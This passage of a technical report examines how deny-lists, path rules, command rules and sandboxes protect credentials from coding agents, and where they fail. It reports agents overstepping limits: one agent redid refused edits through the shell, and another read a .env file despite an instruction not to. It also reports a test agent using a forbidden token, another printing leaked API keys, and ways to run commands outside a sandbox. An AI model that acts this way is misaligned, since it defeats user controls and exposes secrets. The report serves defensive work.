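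Private information is the category closest to credentials. Both actions in it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". The 23 who chose "ask" then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. Participants could not have known in advance that no task would need this information, and someone writing a deny-list has the same problem.

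Yan assigned participants at random only in the first part of the study, then recruited more and put them all in the group with self-written rules, which had been smaller than the others. This probably did not produce the result, because the gap between self-written rules and case-by-case approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the randomly assigned participants.

The experiment's results are harder to apply to developers. It excluded people who work in software, and the participants had no real money or data at stake. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Participants did not have to write a path or know where a file was. They were given four categories in plain language, which made their task much easier than listing credential locations, but the categories were so broad that a firm answer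 could block useful actions.

A deny-list has no "ask" option, and most of the overreach in Yan's experiment got through that option. A developer who adds `~/.ssh` to a deny-list blocks access outright, which participants did in only 16 of 140 rules. That decision may also be easier for a developer, because few programming tasks require the agent to read a private key. The choice is less clear for a project's `.env` file, because the program may not run without it.

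### Errors in setting permissions on files

Two older experiments are closer to path rules, because the participants had to work out which files a setting exposed. In *Usability and Privacy* (2003), Good and Krekelberg asked 12 people to determine which files a computer was sharing through Kazaa, a program for sharing files over the internet. The computer was sharing its entire hard drive, but only 2 of the 12 worked this out. Some of the others thought it was sharing nothing.

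Maxion and Reeder (2005), in *Improving User-Interface Dependability through Mitigation of Human Error*, gave 24 people tasks such as limiting what one colleague could do with a file. Half used the standard permission window in Windows XP, and half used a replacement the researchers had designed. Windows combines the rules for a person with the rules for every group that person belongs to. The standard window showed the combined result only on a separate screen, while the replacement showed it next to the rules.

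On one task, four times as many people succeeded with the replacement as with the standard window, so at most a quarter of those using the standard window succeeded. The replacement also reduced one class of error by up to 94%, which means much of the trouble came from the window's design rather than its users.

Both studies are small and the software is long out of use, but an agent's settings file gives the user even less help than these programs did. It shows the text of each rule but not the files the rule covers. The researchers also told participants which file or computer to consider, which is help that someone writing a deny-list doesn't get.

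In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which personal data an assistant could share with other services to complete a task. Nobody made the right choice for every item, and only 18.7% did for at least 90% of the items. Sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

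Participants were much more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases, even where the task required one. But they shared the name of a chat workspace in 89% of cases where the task did not need it, perhaps because they weren't sure what it was for. An old cached login is more like the workspace name, because developers seldom think of it.

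### Experts and templates

If users are bad at writing these lists, someone else could write them. A security specialist knows far more credential locations than a typical developer, and a company that issues identical laptops could write one list for all of them. The case for this is strong because the SSH folder, for example, is in the same place on almost every machine, so users gain nothing by each having to find it.

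Specialists also make mistakes about what a rule does. Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat wrote a program that at first counted a rule allowing any `find` command as permission to run arbitrary programs, because `find` can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule does not approve those uses of `find`. A second program, which the researchers had written to check the first, contained the same error. Correcting it removed 62 findings. This mistake made the rules look more dangerous than they were, but a mistake could as easily make rules look safer than they are.

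The author of a shared list also doesn't know each user's machine. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish policies that a product applies to everyone from policies that suit one user, and argue that the right permissions depend on the person and the situation. For credentials, a shared list can cover what most machines have in common, but it won't include the text file where one developer keeps passwords for test servers, or a folder that a company's own deployment tool creates.

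Some products already come with a short template. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode by default allows actions inside the project but asks before it reads a `.env` file or touches anything outside the project folder. One advantage over the eleven-line list is that the project folder rule covers the whole home folder without naming any locations. But the template relies on the user to answer the agent's questions well, and Yan's participants often did not.

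Developers would probably adopt a good template if one existed, since they already copy configuration files. Madatha found that 10.1% of configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories, and presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying. But only 6,145 of the about 30,600 files counted were agent files. The other four-fifths were workflow files, so the rate for agent files alone could be quite different.

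The worm's list of locations may be the most thorough template available for deny rules. Rules based on it would cover far more than any of the lists above, but a defender would need to update them whenever the thieves learned of new locations. The rules would also block files that the agent needs for ordinary work, such as the settings of the project's package manager.

### Rules chosen by a model

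A language model could adapt the rules to each user. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 try to reduce how much the user has to specify. Six let the user describe the policy in ordinary language, and five predict the policy from the user's request or from what the agent is doing. The last, by Wu and colleagues, learns from the user's earlier decisions.

Wu and colleagues' system combines data on what similar users chose with a language model that is given examples of the user's past choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it answered only where it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left some decisions open. For a user with no history, its accuracy was 66.9%.

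Wu and colleagues report that the system found 85.2% of the cases it was looking for and that 92.8% of the cases it picked out were correct. If those cases are the ones in which the user agreed to share, as seems likely, the figures imply that the system would have shared about 15% of what the user wanted to withhold. These rates are useful for a travel assistant but rather poor for credentials, since sharing one in seven private keys would be unacceptable.

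Accuracy here also means agreement with the user's choices. The same study found that users share too much, so a system that predicted their choices perfectly would share too much as well.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by also asking whether the model's choice was better than the user's. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether phone apps should have access to things like the camera or contacts, then had six models make the same decisions. The best model matched the majority of participants on 86% of the tasks. Agreement with individuals was lower because people differ. The two models tested for this matched a given person's choices about 67% of the time, and about 70% after reading a short statement of that person's preferences.

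When a participant and the model disagreed about allowing access, the researchers showed the participant the model's decision and reasons. Participants accepted the decision 49% of the time and rejected it 42% of the time. They accepted it in 60% of cases where the model had refused access they had allowed, but in only 27% of cases where it had allowed access they had refused. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests in the study that an app clearly had no good reason to make, whereas individual participants refused them only 55% of the time. Two other models, Grok 3 and a version of DeepSeek-V3, allowed three of the six.

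So a good model can already be a safer judge than the average phone user, and the models in this study are well behind current ones. But both studies gave the model a named item and asked for a decision, whereas someone writing a deny-list has to come up with the items. Models may be good at this too, since the usual locations are in public documentation. A current model could probably write a much longer list than the eleven-line one in a few seconds, and it could then check the machine and remove any folders that don't exist. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much such a list would cover.

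Checking file names would find `.npmrc` but not a password in `notes.txt`. Finding that password requires opening the file, and if a commercial model opens it, the provider receives the password, which the list is supposed to prevent. A scanner that runs entirely on the user's machine avoids this, but scanners miss many passwords, as Apiiro found with gitleaks and TruffleHog.

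## How a written rule is matched to a file

Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from reading a project's `.env` file because it holds a database password. The rule "do not read `.env`" can take four forms, which block different reads because they compare different things. The examples use Claude Code's syntax.

| Form | Example | What it compares | Reads it never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in an instruction file | "Never read `.env`" | Nothing. The model reads the sentence and decides what to do | All of them |
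| Path rule | `Read(.env)` | The path in a request with the pattern in the rule | Files that a program opens by itself |
| Command rule | `Bash(cat .env)` | The text of a command with the pattern in the rule | Reads through the built-in file tools, and commands with different wording |
| Operating-system rule | `./.env` in the sandbox's `denyRead` list | The file that a running program tries to open with the list | Reads by anything outside the sandbox, including the built-in file tools |

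### A sentence in an instruction file

The harness enforces neither instruction files nor sentences in the prompt. The blog eve.gd (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude through Cursor, with an `AGENTS.md` that specifically told it not to read `.env`. Claude read the file anyway. Zhong and colleagues collected 56 public reports of unfollowed instructions, and in 38 of them the model simply ignored the instruction.

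Such reports can't show how often a written instruction works. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure this and published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the test. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on small programs with a one-page rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

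All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations, such as a forbidden route that would finish the job after the permitted one had refused. The rules file had a sentence forbidding each one. For three of the four, Dhuri put a filter between the agents and a mock service to block and log forbidden requests.

With this filter in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked them all. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file made a difference.

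Dhuri had also planned to run both conditions without the filter, but an error in the run script kept it on throughout. The test therefore can't show how often the agents would have succeeded unfiltered, with or without the rules. Only the runs with the neutral file had no filter, and in 7 of those 45 runs the same kinds of request reached the service.

One of the temptations is close to the `.env` case. The agent's own access token did not work, and a more powerful one was in a file the task did not need. The rules file prohibited agents from using any credential they had not been given for the task. OpenCode got such a token through to the service in all 5 runs without a file, in 4 of 5 with the neutral file and in none of 5 with the rules file, although in one of the rules-file runs it tried and the filter stopped it. That rule probably influenced this agent. But this was a secondary measure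 with five runs per condition, and it counted uses of the token, so an agent that read the token without using it would look obedient.

The same file shows that models can interpret the same sentence differently. One instruction was to require a unique key with any request that might be repeated, such as a payment, so that a repeat would do no harm. Another was to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key requirement to parts of the program where the task did not mention it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents read the same text, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

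Dhuri's test program also accidentally left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment variables. In one run, OpenCode listed the variables and printed all four keys.

### A path rule

The harness itself applies a path rule, so the model's opinion of the rule makes no difference.

In Claude Code, the rule `Read(.env)` covers more than the Read tool. Anthropic says that it also blocks the editing and writing tools on the same path, and that Claude Code makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply it to the search tools and to whatever a connected editor shares with the agent. In the shell, the rule covers file commands such as `cat` and any command that takes the file as input with `<`.

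The rule misses scripts that open the file themselves and any command that reads the file without naming it, such as a text search through the whole folder. An agent searching for a setting can therefore print a line of `.env` by accident.

A password can reach the model even if the agent doesn't read the file that contains it. In *Claude Codeの.envを読ませない設定がどこまで効くのか試してみた*, a hands-on test from October 2026, yakumo_09 uses a small program that reads `.env`, fails to connect to its database and prints the connection details, including the password, in the error message. Real database software often does this. If a developer asks an agent to find out why the program fails, the agent will naturally run it, and the harness passes the output to the model. yakumo_09 points out that the password has then already gone to the provider, even if the agent leaves it out of its answer.

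Some path rules look valid but do nothing. Claude Code accepts `Grep(.env)`, which appears to keep the search tool away from the file, but it never checks searches against that rule. The user has to write `Read(.env)` instead. Some projects also have a `.claudeignore` file, named after the file that tells git what to leave out, but according to Anthropic it has no effect.

### A command rule

The command rule `Bash(cat .env)` has no wildcard, so it matches only that exact command. `Bash(cat *)` matches every use of `cat`, including harmless ones. Neither rule affects the built-in Read tool, which doesn't use a shell command.

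If the agent joins several commands, Claude Code splits them and applies a deny rule to each part. Before comparing a command with the rule, it also removes a few known prefixes, such as `timeout`, which limits how long a command may run. But the rule may not match the same program called in a different form, and Anthropic says that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program".

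Chen and Lin studied 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands. They found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the operation, blocked it only partly.

Broader patterns have the opposite problem of blocking harmless commands. `Bash(*.env*)` matches any command that contains `.env`, so it would also stop the agent from saving its work with the message "Document the .env settings".

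### A rule the operating system enforces

With the sandbox on, the operating system applies the user's `Read` deny rules to scripts as well. This stops yakumo_09's program from printing the password, but also from connecting to the database.

This protection covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If a user puts `.env` in the sandbox's `denyRead` list without adding a matching `Read` rule, the built-in Read tool can still open it. According to Anthropic, hooks and MCP servers on the user's machine also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

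Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but not if an allow rule matches the command.

The settings that Alizadeh and colleagues published allow `Bash(*)`. According to the current documentation, settings like these let almost any command that fails in the sandbox run again outside it without prompting the user, unless another setting turns retries off. The sandbox might then stop a script from reading `~/.ssh` on the first attempt but not on the retry.

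### Six products compared

Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses apply such controls.

| Harness | File tools outside the project | User's own path rules | User's own command rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | By path and by tool | Wildcards | Optional |
| Codex | Ask before reading, refuse to write | None | Match the start of a command | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Ask | By path and by tool | Wildcards | None |
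| Gemini CLI | Refuse | By tool only | Regular expressions | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | A best-effort blocklist | Wildcards, only for allowing | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | None | Regular expressions | Optional |

Regular expressions are a more elaborate pattern language than wildcards. "Fallback" means that the harness offers to run a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it. The "Ask" entries describe the file tools and contain little about the shell. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, for instance, a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can.

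Parts of this comparison are already out of date. The table lists no path rules for Codex, but the Codex documentation now describes access profiles that can forbid files by name. *Harness Engineering* reported a stricter default for OpenCode than the current one, which allows access outside the project without asking, according to the version 2 documentation. Zhong and colleagues write that rules for built-in tools do not apply to shell commands, but Claude Code now applies them to the shell commands it recognises. A user who learned one of these products a year ago may therefore be wrong about what a rule does today.

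The same study gives the best picture of how the controls go wrong in practice. Its 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest are from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

They found that failures in the harness's controls contributed to 147 of the reports, including the 77 in which a rule on the built-in tools did not apply to the shell. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed what the command would do. In 41, a sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm. A report can count in more than one group.

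These are counts of reports, so they don't show how often a rule fails. Nobody knows how many sessions there were in total, and people seldom write a public report when a rule works. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show which product is more reliable either, since the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. Of the 290 reports, 83 point out a flaw without demonstrating any harm. The counts do establish that both kinds of failure happen to real users of several products.

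### Which files a pattern covers

Even a control that works perfectly protects only the files its pattern matches. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives four ways to begin a path in a `Read` rule. A path starts from the top of the disk if it begins with `//`, from a folder tied to the settings file if it begins with `/`, from the home folder if it begins with `~/`, and from the folder the agent is currently working in if it begins with `./` or has no prefix.

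The table applies the documented behaviour to an agent that starts in `~/code/app` and stays there. The rules are in the project's shared settings.

| Deny rule | `~/code/app/.env` | `~/code/app/api/.env` | `~/code/app/.env.local` | `~/code/other/.env` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open |
| `Read(/.env)` | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| `Read(.env.*)` | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
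| `Read(//**/.env)` | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Blocked |

None of the four rules covers all four files, though each looks like a reasonable translation of "do not read `.env`". A bare file name matches at any depth below the current folder, while a leading slash limits the match to one location. The rule in the sample Codex profile, which forbids names ending in `.env`, would also miss `.env.local`.

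Blocking every such file on the disk takes two rules, `Read(//**/.env)` and `Read(//**/.env.*)`. The second also blocks `.env.example`, a template without real passwords that many projects include to show which settings to fill in. yakumo_09 found another match without secrets on a personal Mac, `.env.omni`, which an extension had created. The same extension had stored a real access token in `.omni/mcp-token`, which no pattern for `.env` files would match.

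An asterisk can also mean different things in rules within the same settings file. In a path rule, a single asterisk matches text within one folder or file name, but in a command rule it matches any text, including spaces and slashes. A space before the asterisk can matter too, because `Bash(ls *)` matches only the command `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

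A developer who blocks `.env.*` will probably want an exception for `.env.example`. In Claude Code, the obvious approach of adding an allow rule for that file has no effect, because even a very specific allow rule can't override a deny rule.

The exception has to be another deny rule whose pattern starts with an exclamation mark, `Read(!.env.example)`. It works only if it comes after the rule it modifies, in the same settings file. It can't modify a rule whose pattern starts with `/`, `~/` or `//`, so a user who blocks these files across the whole disk can't make the exception this way.

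Claude Code's sandbox settings follow different conventions from its permission rules. When two sandbox read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path takes precedence. A single slash at the start of a path means the top of the disk, so `/Users/alice/.ssh` is correct in the sandbox settings, although it protects the wrong folder in a permission rule.

OpenCode lets a later allow rule make an exception to an earlier deny rule. Someone used to Claude Code, where the order of deny and allow rules doesn't matter, might put a broad allow rule at the end of the list and cancel the deny rules above it. This mistake is more dangerous than a failed exception in Claude Code, because a failed exception blocks a file the agent needs and the user soon finds out.

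Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat misread `find` rules for a similar reason. Claude Code makes an exception that the rule doesn't show.

Kapner and colleagues studied 3,171 repositories, and their second program agreed with the first on 8,435 of the 8,547 findings that could be settled. But both programs shared an error, which comparing their results could not reveal. The error accounted for 36 of the 161 findings of overly broad permissions in settings files, and correcting it left 16 repositories with no such findings. They now recommend testing how a particular version of a product behaves, including its documented exceptions, before judging anyone's rules.

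### Links and copies

A file can be reached under two names. A symbolic link is an entry that points to another file, so a link called `settings` in the project could lead to `.env`. Claude Code handles this cautiously by applying a deny rule if either the link or the file it leads to matches, and an allow rule only if both do.

Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule for a link to a folder did not cover requests that used the folder's real location. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so the rule `Read(//etc/**)` would not have covered requests for the same files under `/private/etc`.

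No such check exists for a copy, because nothing on the disk connects it to the original. If a developer copies `.env` to `old-settings.txt` before changing it, neither a path rule for `.env` nor an operating-system rule for the same path prevents the copy from being read. In Dhuri's test, the token that OpenCode tried to use despite the rules file came from `.env.backup`. `Read(.env)` would not have covered that file, though `Read(.env.*)` would.

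### A rule that guarded the wrong repository

The meaning of a rule can also change while the agent is working. Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a project for teaching secure software development, with the code in one repository and the lessons in another. Both repositories had a folder called `content`. To protect the one in the code repository, the team added the rule `Edit(./content/**)` to that repository's settings.

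The session began in the code repository and then moved to the lessons. Because a path that starts with `./` is relative to the agent's current folder, the rule then applied to the lessons instead. It blocked edits to the lessons, which were the purpose of the session, and no longer protected the folder it was written for.

The agent reported that the edit tool had been refused, then made the same changes through the shell. Bell Main at first thought a content-safety rule was blocking the deliberately insecure examples in the lessons. The agent traced the refusals to the dot only later.

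The team's rule against reading the code repository's `.env` file also began with `./`, so that file had lost its protection during the same session. Nobody had noticed, because a rule that matches nothing produces no error. The team found the problem only because a similar rule happened to block something they needed.

Removing the dot keeps `/content/**` fixed to one folder, but for a rule in project settings that folder is the one where the session started, which is not necessarily the repository that contains the rule. Bell Main therefore held back the change until someone could test it. The planned test starts a fresh session and tries to change the protected folder with both the edit tool and a shell command, first from the top of the repository, then from a subfolder and then from the other repository. It also checks that the agent can't edit its own settings file, which nothing had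 prevented before.

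## Whether a deny-list can be complete

Even if every rule on a deny-list blocks exactly the files its author had in mind, on every access, the list can still fail because it has no rule for some credential. Whether a user can rule out such a gap depends on what the user would have to know.

### The condition for completeness

Let S(t) be the protected set at time t. Its members are places the agent could read, so a password that appears in three files counts three times. Let D be everything the deny-list covers, including files that do not exist yet but would match one of its rules. The list is complete only if

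S(t) ⊆ D at every moment t when the agent can run.

In words, every member of the protected set must also be in D. The condition for an allow-list A is different. It is safe if

A ∩ S(t) = ∅ at every such moment,

which means that A and the protected set share nothing.

A user checking a deny-list has to go through S(t), which requires knowing about every credential on the machine, whereas a user checking an allow-list only has to go through A. If A is a project folder with 400 files, the user only has to check those files and can ignore a token that a cloud tool saved in the home folder years ago. The project folder may also contain a secret, but the user knows which files to search.

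An allow-list A is equivalent to a deny-list whose D is everything except A, because if A and S(t) share nothing, S(t) lies entirely inside that D. But with an allow-list, the user only has to list what the agent may have. Everything else falls into D automatically, including files the user has never heard of.

A deny-list can easily cover all of S(t) by denying every file, but it is hard to cover S(t) without also blocking files the task needs. Writing an allow-list takes foresight too, because the user must predict which files the task will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it access. Still, most developers know their own project better than they know where two dozen tools save their logins.

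### How the protected set grows

The condition has to hold at every moment, and S(t) changes. For example, a developer's machine holds an SSH key, a set of AWS keys and one project with a `.env` file. On Monday, a deny-list with the rules `Read(~/.ssh/**)`, `Read(~/.aws/**)` and `Read(.env)` is complete. Three ordinary things happen on Tuesday.

| Event | New member of S(t) | Does Monday's list cover it? |
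|---|---|---|
| The developer installs a hosting company's command-line tool and logs in | A token in a new folder in the home folder | No |
| A build copies an API key from `.env` into the finished website | `dist/app.js` | No |
| The program fails to connect to its database and logs the connection details | A password in `logs/error.log` | No |

Nobody decided to store a credential in any of these events, and the agent itself can cause them. If the sandbox is off, an agent that runs the build copies the key into `dist/app.js` and may then open that file to check the build. If the sandbox is on, the `.env` rule stops the agent's build from reading the key, but copies from the developer's earlier builds remain.

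Build and deployment steps can copy credentials into the finished program. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined about 2,000 web applications in one organisation and found that 113 of them sent at least one live credential to visitors' browsers. Scanning the source code for secrets did not prevent this, because a credential can enter the finished program without ever having been in the repository. The study covered what servers send out, not what is on developers' disks, and some of the routes exist only on deployment servers. But a build that inserts a key on a server will do the same on a laptop if the laptop has the key.

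Software that people install for safety can also add to S(t). *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that keeps a sealed record of what an agent did, for later audits. At all of its levels of detail, the recorder stores the text that goes to the model, so if a user pastes a password into a prompt, the password may end up in the record. The built-in scanner does not look for passwords, but a separate masking step can remove such data if the user sets it up.

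Members also leave S(t), for instance when a developer deletes an old key. Removals never make a complete list incomplete, but they don't help with additions. To be certain that the list was still complete, a user would have to check it again after every installation, build and error message.

### The arithmetic of copies

A deny-list must cover every copy of a secret to keep it from the agent. If the list covers each copy independently with probability q, it covers all k copies with probability q^k. The table illustrates this with k = 8.

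| Chance of covering any one copy (q) | All 8 copies of one secret | All 80 copies of ten secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If a deny-list has a 99% chance of covering each copy of a secret, it is more likely than not to miss at least one copy when ten secrets have 80 copies in total. For a 95% chance of covering all 80, the chance of covering each copy, q, would have to be about 0.9994.

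Eight copies per secret may be too many, because GitGuardian's average of roughly eight locations per secret does not measure copies on one disk. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of 818 public repositories containing 4,457 different secrets in 15,084 places. That is 3.4 places per secret, counting old versions of files. With 3.4 copies of each of ten secrets, the chance that the deny-list covers every copy is 0.03 at q = 0.9 and 0.71 at q = 0.99.

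The bigger problem with the calculation is that it assumes independence, which is rarely true of files. If all eight copies of a secret are in one folder, a single folder rule covers them, so the chance of covering them all is q instead of q^8. For ten secrets in ten such folders, the chance of covering every copy is 0.35 at q = 0.9 and 0.90 at q = 0.99, far higher than in the table.

Users also miss items in groups. Suppose an editor keeps old versions of every file in one folder, including copies of all ten secrets. A user who doesn't know about this folder misses ten copies at once. If only half of users know about it, at most half can have a complete list. The calculation that treats misses as independent therefore probably overstates how often a list is incomplete, but understates how much an incomplete list leaves unprotected.

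### Silent errors and visible ones

Both kinds of list will contain mistakes, so it matters which mistakes people notice.

| | An entry is missing | An entry is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list | The agent can read a secret, and nothing signals it | The agent cannot read a file it needs, and work stops |
| Allow-list | The agent cannot read a file it needs, and work stops | The agent can read a secret, and nothing signals it |

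People are more likely to forget an entry than to write one they didn't intend, so missing entries matter more. When a user forgets an entry in an allow-list, an error message appears and the user adds it. Forgetting an entry in a deny-list produces no error, whether the agent reads the file tomorrow, in a year or never.

In their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should deny access unless it has been explicitly permitted. They called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. If designers make a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission, it tends to refuse legitimate access, and they soon hear about it. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that designers of a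 large system will fail to consider some objects properly, and that the default determines whether those objects are accessible.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access by default may no longer be enough for connected cars and planes. Refusing access is safe only if the refusal itself causes no harm. Refusing a coding agent's request to read a file usually just delays its work. An agent that loses access halfway through changing a live database could do more damage, but that is a reason to plan such jobs carefully rather than to leave the home folder open.

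Agents also weaken the 1975 argument because it assumes that a person will see the refusal and complain. An agent that is refused access may instead look for another way to finish the job, as the one in Bell Main's project did. The user can therefore see that an allow entry is missing only if the harness shows them refusals.

With either an allow-list or a deny-list, the errors people notice are refusals, and they naturally respond by permitting more. Someone who keeps adding entries to an allow-list may eventually permit a folder that contains a secret, and nothing will alert them to the mistake. The allow-list still has the advantage that it exposes a folder only if someone has added it.

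Silent errors also make a deny-list hard to test. If an agent works for a month without reading a secret, the list may be complete, or the agent may have had no reason to open the files the list omits. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. For a deny-list, that means counting the credentials the agent could have read, which again requires a full inventory of S(t).

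### Ranum's argument about numbers

Ranum (2005), who designed early firewalls, criticised deny-lists as "Enumerating Badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised about 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. It would have been much easier to list those 30 and block everything else.

Ranum gives an example from a firewall product he wrote in 1994, which searched system logs for signs of trouble. The first version looked for known bad entries. The second discarded entries known to be uninteresting and reported the rest, and it found problems he would never have thought to look for.

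The proportions are different for credentials, where the items to block are the smaller group. A laptop may have hundreds of thousands of files, of which perhaps a few dozen hold a secret, so a deny-list of individual files would be much shorter than an allow-list. An allow-list is manageable only because one entry can name a whole project folder.

Ranum's other point, that whoever writes a list of bad things has to keep up with other people, does apply here. In his case, hundreds of new threats appeared every month. For credentials, those people are the makers of developer tools, who choose where to save a token without asking anyone. Chen and Lin found the same problem in lists of forbidden commands, which would need 217 more commands on average to fully block the operations they were meant to block.

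### When a deny-list is good enough

Ranum also says that listing bad things worked in the early days of networks, when there were about 15 well-known ways to break in and an administrator could think about each one and block it. A closed, centrally managed machine may be in the same position today. If an administrator installs all the software, places two credentials at known paths and prevents any further installation, S(t) hardly changes, and someone can check it against D.

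A deny-list can be complete on a closed machine that the administrator knows thoroughly. But a machine used for software development is hard to keep closed, because the agent installs packages, runs builds and writes logs as part of its work. An administrator who knows the machine that well would also do better to write an allow-list from the same knowledge, or to remove any credentials the agent doesn't need.

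A better defence of partial lists is that they prevent common accidents. A complete list must cover every sensitive file, but the number of accidents a list prevents depends on which files an agent is likely to open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of accidental reads of secrets involve `.env` files, 20% involve the SSH folder and the folders of the big cloud tools, and 10% involve a hundred other places. A list covering the first two groups would prevent 90% of the accidents by naming only a handful of locations. Some of its rules, such as the one for SSH keys, also have almost no downside.

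This justifies writing a short list, but not relying on it against an attacker. A malicious package can try every location on a list like Shai-Hulud's and needs only one that the user forgot to deny. A Coding Horror blog post, also titled *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, describes such lists as acceptable "in helper roles for spot fixes" but fatally flawed as the main defence, which is about right.

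Users can also write broad rules that cover files they don't know about. Many Linux programs keep their settings in `~/.config`, so the rule `Read(~/.config/**)` also covers tokens that tools save there later. Broad rules are the best way to keep a deny-list from going out of date, but this one misses tools that create their own folder elsewhere, such as `~/.aws`, and blocks harmless settings that a task may need. It also doesn't protect copies inside the project, because the agent has to be able to read the project.

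A user could go further and deny the whole home folder. If the project is also in that folder, it needs an exception, which Claude Code allows in its sandbox settings but not in its permission rules. A rule that denies everything in the home folder except one project is effectively an allow-list for that folder. As the rules of a deny-list get broader, it takes on more of the advantages and drawbacks of default-deny.

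### Finding secrets by their content

Because scanners search by content, users don't need to know where their credentials are. They can run a scanner before a session and add a deny rule for each credential it finds, or use one to filter what the harness passes to the model. A scanner may catch Tuesday's token, key and password even if nobody thought to list them. How much this helps depends on how many secrets the scanner misses.

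Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on their 818 repositories. The best, Gitleaks, found 88% of the distinct secrets at least once, and the other eight found between 17% and 67%. Finding one copy of a secret is not enough if others remain. Gitleaks found 86% of all copies, but TruffleHog found 52% of the secrets and only 31% of the copies. The scanners missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing patterns and skipped file types. For example, one scanner skipped web pages, although these were among the most common places for secrets.

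These scanners have changed since 2023, and their scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) give results for CredData, another collection of code with labelled secrets. Gitleaks found 24% of the secrets. CredSweeper, the best of the existing tools, found 81%, but Samsung publishes both CredSweeper and CredData. Biringa and Kul report 97.5% for their own program, but that figure isn't comparable. As they describe it, the program sorts strings into eight types of credential and has no category for ordinary text, so the figure seems to measure how well it identifies the type of a known secret, not how well it finds secrets.

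A scanner can miss a key because of the key's last character or the character after it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed artificial keys in different kinds of text. Mishra's own scanner missed keys to the email service SendGrid whenever they ended in a hyphen, which happens by chance for one key in 64. The scanner's pattern required a word boundary after the last character, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark does not form one. Gitleaks, another scanner, recognised most types of key only if the next character came from a fixed set.

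In a small study, Mishra compared three scanners on ten types of credential and found that each scanner detected either every sample of a type or none. A scanner that lacks a working pattern for one company's keys will miss all of them, much as a user who has forgotten a tool will leave everything it saved off the deny-list.

A scanner can be complete for known credential formats, but some credentials have no recognisable form. An earlier paper on the same agent recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a scanner with patterns for 14 kinds of key. In ten test runs, the scanner removed all 14 keys that the researchers had planted. But older keys for the database service Pinecone use the same standard format for random identifiers as the recorder's own labels for its runs, so no pattern can distinguish a key from a label.

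A language model can do better by reading the surrounding text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds secrets and personal data and is small enough to run on a laptop, so the secrets don't have to go to a provider. On CredData, it flagged 96.5% of the pieces of text that belonged to secrets, and 75% of what it flagged was correct. This is a large improvement on Gitleaks, although the two tools' scores count different things.

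However, the model relies on context. In simple artificial sentences, it found 71% of secrets when a description such as "my password is" came before the secret, 42% when the description came after, and 36% when there was none. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss secrets in new formats and tokens specific to one project, and recommend using it as one of several layers of protection.

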